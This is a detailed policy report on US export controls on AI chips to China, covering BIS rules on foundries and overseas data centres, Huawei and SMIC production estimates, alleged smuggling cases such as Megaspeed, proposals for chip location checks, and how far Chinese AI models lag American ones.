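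이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the two transistor checks no longer clear a chip for shipment if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is located or headquartered in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Suppose a start-up in Singapore orders a chip with 20 billion transistors from Samsung. Before November 19, Samsung could count the transistors, package the chip and ship it. Now the start-up needs BIS's approval as a designer, or Samsung needs a licence. Samsung and five other South Korean companies are among the 24 approved packagers, and 이 expects them to lose business.

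The change may matter most for Chinese phone companies. TSMC has made phone chips for Xiaomi and Oppo, and Patel and colleagues argue that this helped Huawei by leaving SMIC's scarce advanced capacity free for AI chips. If TSMC now needs licences for those orders and BIS refuses them, the phone companies will have to compete with Huawei for capacity at SMIC. Patel and colleagues also believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network chips and data centre processors from TSMC. The remaining checks on chip designers should make that harder.

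### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A suspended BIS rule would close another gap by extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. The rule adds the owners' shares together, so it would cover a chip factory owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first suspended the rule after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in late 2025. The rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), but BIS extended the suspension by two months just before then. On November 9, China's commerce ministry also extended by two months its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and other organisations, and attributed the decision to trade talks with the United States (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The matching extensions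 are strong evidence that both governments are using these controls to bargain with each other.

The suspension of the affiliates rule helps companies such as Huawei, which has built a network of chip factories under other names. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost none in 2022. Suppliers still need a licence if they know that a Chinese factory makes advanced chips, whoever owns it. The affiliates rule would add protection where a factory claims to make only older chips. But it would miss any company that Huawei controls but owns less than half of. BIS also expected the first year of the suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245.

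### What SMIC can make

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is a third-generation 7nm process. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its latest chips. SMIC does this without EUV by exposing some layers up to four times (heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*).

SMIC's N+3 process can look better or worse depending on the measurement. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that its finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest chips. They call that comparison true but cherry-picked, and put N+3 level with TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that is several generations old. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and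 Samsung. The Huawei processor's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on one watt, though some of that difference comes from Apple's design.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but in February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Huawei has since switched to smaller dies, which Epoch AI thinks was meant to improve the yield. Its new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. If 40% of the larger dies worked and defects fall at random, about 58% of the smaller ones would. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with three for a similar product at TSMC (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

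### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates vary widely, partly because Huawei stockpiled foreign parts and partly because some sources count dies and others count finished chips, which often contain two dies.

| Year | Patel and colleagues (September 2025) | Epoch AI | Other figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 507,000 | | |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 or fewer (Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, June 2025) |
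| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from Chinese-made HBM | 1.5 million | about 600,000 910Cs (Huawei's plan, as reported by Bloomberg in 2025) |

Kessler was describing Huawei's production capacity, so he may have left out chips it assembled from TSMC's dies. The Bloomberg figure, repeated in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, covers only one model. Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, enough for about 800,000 chips with two dies each.

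The largest disagreement is over 2026, and memory explains it. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its foreign HBM and depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker, for about two million stacks. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei used it anyway. In Epoch AI's breakdown, half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to that in phones. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues predicted, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

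The 950PR reads its memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the first stage of answering a question, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once and calculation speed matters more than memory speed. The 950DT has the same processor with faster memory, for writing the answer.

SMIC's capacity probably does not limit Huawei. At the yield estimated above, making all the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take a little over 2,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 a month for 7nm-class and better chips in 2026. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia than design skill. Both claims may be right if Huawei gets the wafers it needs and smaller designers do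 not, or the estimates of SMIC's capacity and yield may be too high.

### An Ascend 950DT and an Nvidia B300

The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is Huawei's best AI chip. The B300 is an improved version of Nvidia's B200.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.8 times |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 times |
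| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2 times |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 times |

The B300's lead is larger on 4-bit numbers because Nvidia designed it to be especially fast at them. The Ascend's TPP is about 8,000, half the H200's. The gap in memory speed is much smaller, and may disappear per dollar if Epoch AI is right that the Ascend costs about half as much. In practice, Nvidia's better software probably widens its lead.

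Huawei's Ascend 950DT almost certainly uses more electricity than Nvidia's B300 for the same work. The B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, so the 950DT would have to run on about 310 watts to match its efficiency on 8-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's previous generation, drew about four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and more than twice as much for each calculation. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters less there than it would in the United States.

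Chinese companies are using these chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. "Substantial" is vague, and the statement is about running a model, not training one. Training has been harder. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

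### Did the controls slow production or speed up self-reliance?

The controls have held down Chinese production. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is less than a third of that, and half of those chips have slow memory. Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis supports tighter controls, but Beijing also seems to see memory as a constraint, since Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax the limits on HBM.

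The main argument that export controls hastened China's self-reliance is that they brought Chinese toolmakers more customers. Before 2022, a Chinese chip factory had little reason to risk using a local etching machine when it could buy a proven American one. Duchâtel and Sel call the controls a "catalyst" because they gave Chinese suppliers a chance to try out their products, and those suppliers are now gaining market share. Huawei has its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which has raised $2.8 billion.

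But China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. Duchâtel and Sel cite estimates that its government spent between €87 billion and €140 billion on the industry from 2014 to 2024. In November 2025, it ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Ma (2026) quotes the view that the shift to Chinese chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If that is true, selling China more American chips or machines now would not win the market back. SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion that quarter is weak evidence of progress in AI processors, because the products the company credited for it were mostly supporting parts, such as controllers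 and special types of memory.

Huawei also now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, so Huawei has to get most of the improvement by putting more silicon in each package.

China's memory shortage should ease first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as CXMT expands. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period, because SMIC can't match TSMC's transistors without EUV. By then, the limits on memory will matter less than the limits on chipmaking machines, which the United States can't enforce without Dutch and Japanese help.

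## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy the best American AI chips can buy ones that someone has diverted to China, in breach of US law, after a seemingly lawful sale elsewhere. They can also rent chips in data centres abroad. Renting was generally legal until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for large rentals of this kind.

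### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power based on 8-bit speed, so one B200 counts as about 2.3. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

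Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first listed public allegations of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The result depends heavily on the second adjustment. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, and investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median guess, the true total is 800,000. At a detection rate of 80%, it is 250,000, and at 10%, it is 2 million. Epoch AI partly based its guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

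Epoch AI's other method estimates sales within China, where dealing in these chips is legal, so some sellers talk to reporters. It multiplies the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of allegations. The similarity is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because some of the same chips and news stories appear in both calculations.

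Other researchers reached lower but compatible figures. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, made an estimate for 2025. The table uses the median figures from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Year and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
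| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

These are not three independent measurements. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's way of modelling the market.

Trade statistics offer separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but not from Chinese customs. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, and many servers contain no AI chips.

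### The main prosecutions

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on either.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | US criminal investigation |
| Aperia and Li Ming | about 15,600 | charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | guilty plea in the United States |
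| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | US charges |

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that several of its employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, which passed most of them to brokers who sent them to China. According to the indictment, the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

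The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, because prosecutors also claim that most of the servers went there. If we count only the $510 million from this indictment and leave out Megaspeed, the total across the listed allegations falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 60,000. That is still a lot of computing power, but much of the estimate depends on claims that prosecutors have yet to prove or even spell out.

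More charges followed in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported a case against a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. It became the best-known diversion case in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He returned on November 23.

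Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The main allegation is based on the other 50,000, which might have gone to China but might also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

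US officials have confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed but not its findings. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after seeing signs of possible diversion and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore, and the Justice Department took charge of the criminal investigation. The statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

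On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company based on risk alone. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing matters more for spare parts, software and purchases from other suppliers.

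Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone somewhere else (Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported any chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). Malaysian police have been looking into US claims that chips were diverted through the country since April 2025, but the home minister would not say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)).

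By late November, none of the three governments had publicly confirmed that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China. Evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers doesn't help settle this, because those customers could legally use its chips over a network.

### Why renting was legal

Suppose a Chinese AI company wanted to use 5,000 H100s in 2025. It could not import them, and because of the headquarters test it could not buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Singaporean company could buy the chips without a US licence, install them in Malaysia and rent them to the Chinese company, which would upload its code and data and download the trained model.

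In January 2009, BIS published an opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to US export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who gets only the results of a calculation receives none of these. Some limits did apply, such as the requirement that the data centre check its customers against sanctions lists.

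Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent are rough. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent, so Chinese companies can't have rented more than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including Western cloud services. Epoch AI's figures imply almost 2 million without those services. The difference suggests that Chinese companies rent 700,000 to 800,000, slightly more than the median estimate for smuggling. This is a crude estimate because the two groups may also disagree about how much computing power is inside China.

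### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control the growth of overseas data centres with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It capped how many could go to most countries but exempted a group of allies from the cap, according to Export Compliance Daily. The cap for a typical country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips.

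Under a US export rule, companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could get a general approval to build data centres abroad, but the rule limited the share of their computing power they could put in each place (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). It also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced models, so a Chinese company could not simply obtain such a model after someone else had trained it.

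Chip companies objected strongly. In its comments to BIS, SIA (2025) wrote that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and that officials had drafted it without formally consulting the industry. SIA also rejected BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect most AI technology. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but allied governments also complained, since many of them were not on the list of 18 countries.

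In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, but took 18 months to do so. Meanwhile, the published regulations still required licences that BIS had told companies they did not need. In May 2026 GAO decided that the announcement was a rule and could not take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect, because GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, but thought it added to the confusion.

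The confusion extended to the headquarters test, part of which BIS had moved into the Diffusion Rule. On May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell the best chips to buyers such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

"Until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define the term. The guidance also covered only the supply of chips to Chinese-owned companies, so the Singaporean company in the example could still buy chips and rent them out.

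### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with its rule of November 19, which regulates the chips a data centre uses rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives access to a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies based in Macau or other countries in Group D:5. BIS will judge applications case by case.

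The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that starts with only European customers and later takes on a large Chinese one will need a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Morrison Foerster explains that a server maker also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a mostly foreign machine.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing that by a chip's TPP gives the largest number of chips that stays within the limit.

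| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Eight-chip servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 27 |

The H100 and the H200 have the same limit because total processing performance (TPP) doesn't count memory, so a Chinese company that mainly wants to run models is better off renting H200s, which have more memory.

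A Chinese company could still train a useful model within the limit, but slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so the cluster was 2.7 times the new limit. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. On 758 chips, it would take about five months. But V3 is two years old, and leading developers use far more computing power for their current models.

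A company might try to get around the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. BIS therefore adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as one. This should limit training fairly well, because training needs fast links for thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. It will do less to limit the use of finished models, because each site can answer its own users without a link to the others.

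The limit may apply to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's customers based in restricted countries combined. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" based in a restricted country, which suggests that each customer has its own limit. Morrison Foerster describe a limit on the total a data centre provides to such companies, and suggest that operators may want to keep those customers' computing power separate. If three Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, it needs a licence if the limit is combined, but not if each customer has its own.

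Data centres that already provided this much computing power before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user, if the companies involved meet reporting and due diligence conditions. This exemption could be large, since ByteDance and Alibaba both rely on such systems. It is also hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can be switched to training a language model. To detect this, an operator would have to monitor what its customer runs, which many cloud companies promise not to do.

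BIS now also requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Sellers are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and they report the sale. They therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, but not Microsoft's. An American company still needs a licence to rent Chinese customers more computing power than the limit allows.

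The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. The rule does not ban data centres from going abroad, but Trump told a White House briefing on November 20 that the administration was stopping them from doing so because China would end up with them all, EconoTimes reported.

The rule seems to let Chinese companies rent computing power inside the United States, unless another restriction applies to the customer or to what it uses the computing power for. BIS describes the rule as covering overseas data centres, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas is never exported.

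### Does BIS have the power to do this?

Morrison Foerster mainly objects to the rule's "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. BIS now thinks that an operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may have broken the law. The firm also advises companies to send BIS comments on the limit and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

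BIS has strong legal authority over sales of new chips, because the law has long let it restrict exports according to how the buyer will use them. Its authority is weaker when a data centre already owns the chips. BIS can argue that taking on a large Chinese customer changes the chips' use, and its regulations treat a change of use abroad as a transfer. But an operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed how its chips are used. That may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future purchases rather than fines.

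Opponents can also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026. It would explicitly let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, and opponents can argue that the House would have had little need to grant this power if BIS already had it. Latham & Watkins write that the recent chip rules had highlighted what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers. BIS would presumably answer that it has regulated the chips, not the access. A court may never settle the question, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review, which leaves challengers with narrower arguments.

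The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. It would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and could also cover data centres inside the United States. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies will have to check foreign customers more strictly and keep better records of what they provide.

### Could chips report where they are?

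In most of the diversion cases, the seller lost track of the chips after delivery. CNAS proposes software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, and suggests that BIS require this proof regularly as a condition of export licences. Bills in Congress would require some form of tracking, and the White House's 2025 AI plan supported exploring the idea.

The usual design measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The owner can delay a reply but can't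 make it arrive sooner, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted the secret key.

A slow response proves much less, because the network may be congested. A chip that never responds may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or kept offline for security. The check would therefore mainly identify chips that officials don't need to worry about. In the Megaspeed case, it could have quickly narrowed down the 50,000 processors that Nvidia had not found, though inspectors would still have had to look for the rest.

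Location checks can't detect renting, because a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a company in Beijing were using it around the clock.

Nvidia has opposed making such features compulsory. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against a switch that lets someone else disable a chip, but a weaker one against a check that only measures the delay of a signed reply. Any extra software that communicates with outside systems still adds some risk. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry, since a few days before Reber's statement Chinese officials had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20.

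Nvidia has since developed software that can estimate a chip's location, but installation is optional, and a smuggler would not install it. BIS could now require many buyers to install it without a new law, by making it a condition of the licences that companies in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries need.

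## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, but by most measures its best public models are only three to seven months behind. The controls probably explain a good part of the gap in computing power. Their effect on the models is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with free access to American chips.

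### Computing power

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026). China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, but many of them are slow.

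Other estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | China's share | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | just over 5% | chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
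| Epoch AI, October 2026 | about 10% | chips that have ended up in China since 2022 |
| ChinaTalk | about an eighth | all computing power Chinese companies can use, including rentals abroad |

Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would raise the lowest figure to about 8%. On any of these counts, Google alone, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, has more than all of China.

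China seems to be shorter of AI chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put its data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is more than two-fifths of the American figure, whereas China has one-seventh of America's AI computing power. The comparison is loose because many of these data centres contain no AI chips.

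### The largest data centres

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. It has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat those could remove, which shows roughly how much electricity the servers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000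 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

The estimate depends heavily on which chips are assumed to be inside, and its 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

In August 2024, the world's largest AI data centre was about the size of Horinger, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that pace, Horinger would then have about 3% of the largest site's computing power.

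The size of a single site matters most for training very large models. Chinese companies can also train models abroad, so these figures compare what the two countries have built rather than what their companies can use.

### How far behind are the models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The proxy is inexact because Chinese companies such as ByteDance keep some of their best models closed.

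The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes an open-weight model's score on an index built for comparing models over time and finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

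The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so measuring it at release understates the usual lag.

Most other comparisons give longer lags. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. TIME cites an Epoch AI average that directly compares Chinese and American models.

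| Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese and American models, long-run average cited by TIME | 7 months |

Developers can train their models on questions like those in public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. All these figures also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

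One widely reported figure makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the United States led by less than three percentage points in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. But that percentage is meaningless because Arena's scale has no meaningful zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is still a small lead, though people often can't tell which of two answers to a hard question is right.

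Chinese models have become more useful for work, whether or not their lag behind American models has shrunk. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August 2026, SemiAnalysis found that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could handle many of the same coding tasks as American models. According to SemiAnalysis, people did not use DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

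### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it.

A month later, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described a more cautious mood in the industry. At a conference in Beijing, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research.

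Chinese executives have reason to blame a chip shortage for being behind, but also to play it down, because Beijing wants to hear that Chinese chips are good enough. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence of whether the controls have held them back than their statements are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". The tripling of H200 server prices in mainland China also suggests that they prefer Western chips.

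### How much of the gap did the controls cause?

In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other places covered by the new export rule had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. If China had kept a 20% share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents inside the country at the end of 2025, but it probably had about 2 million.

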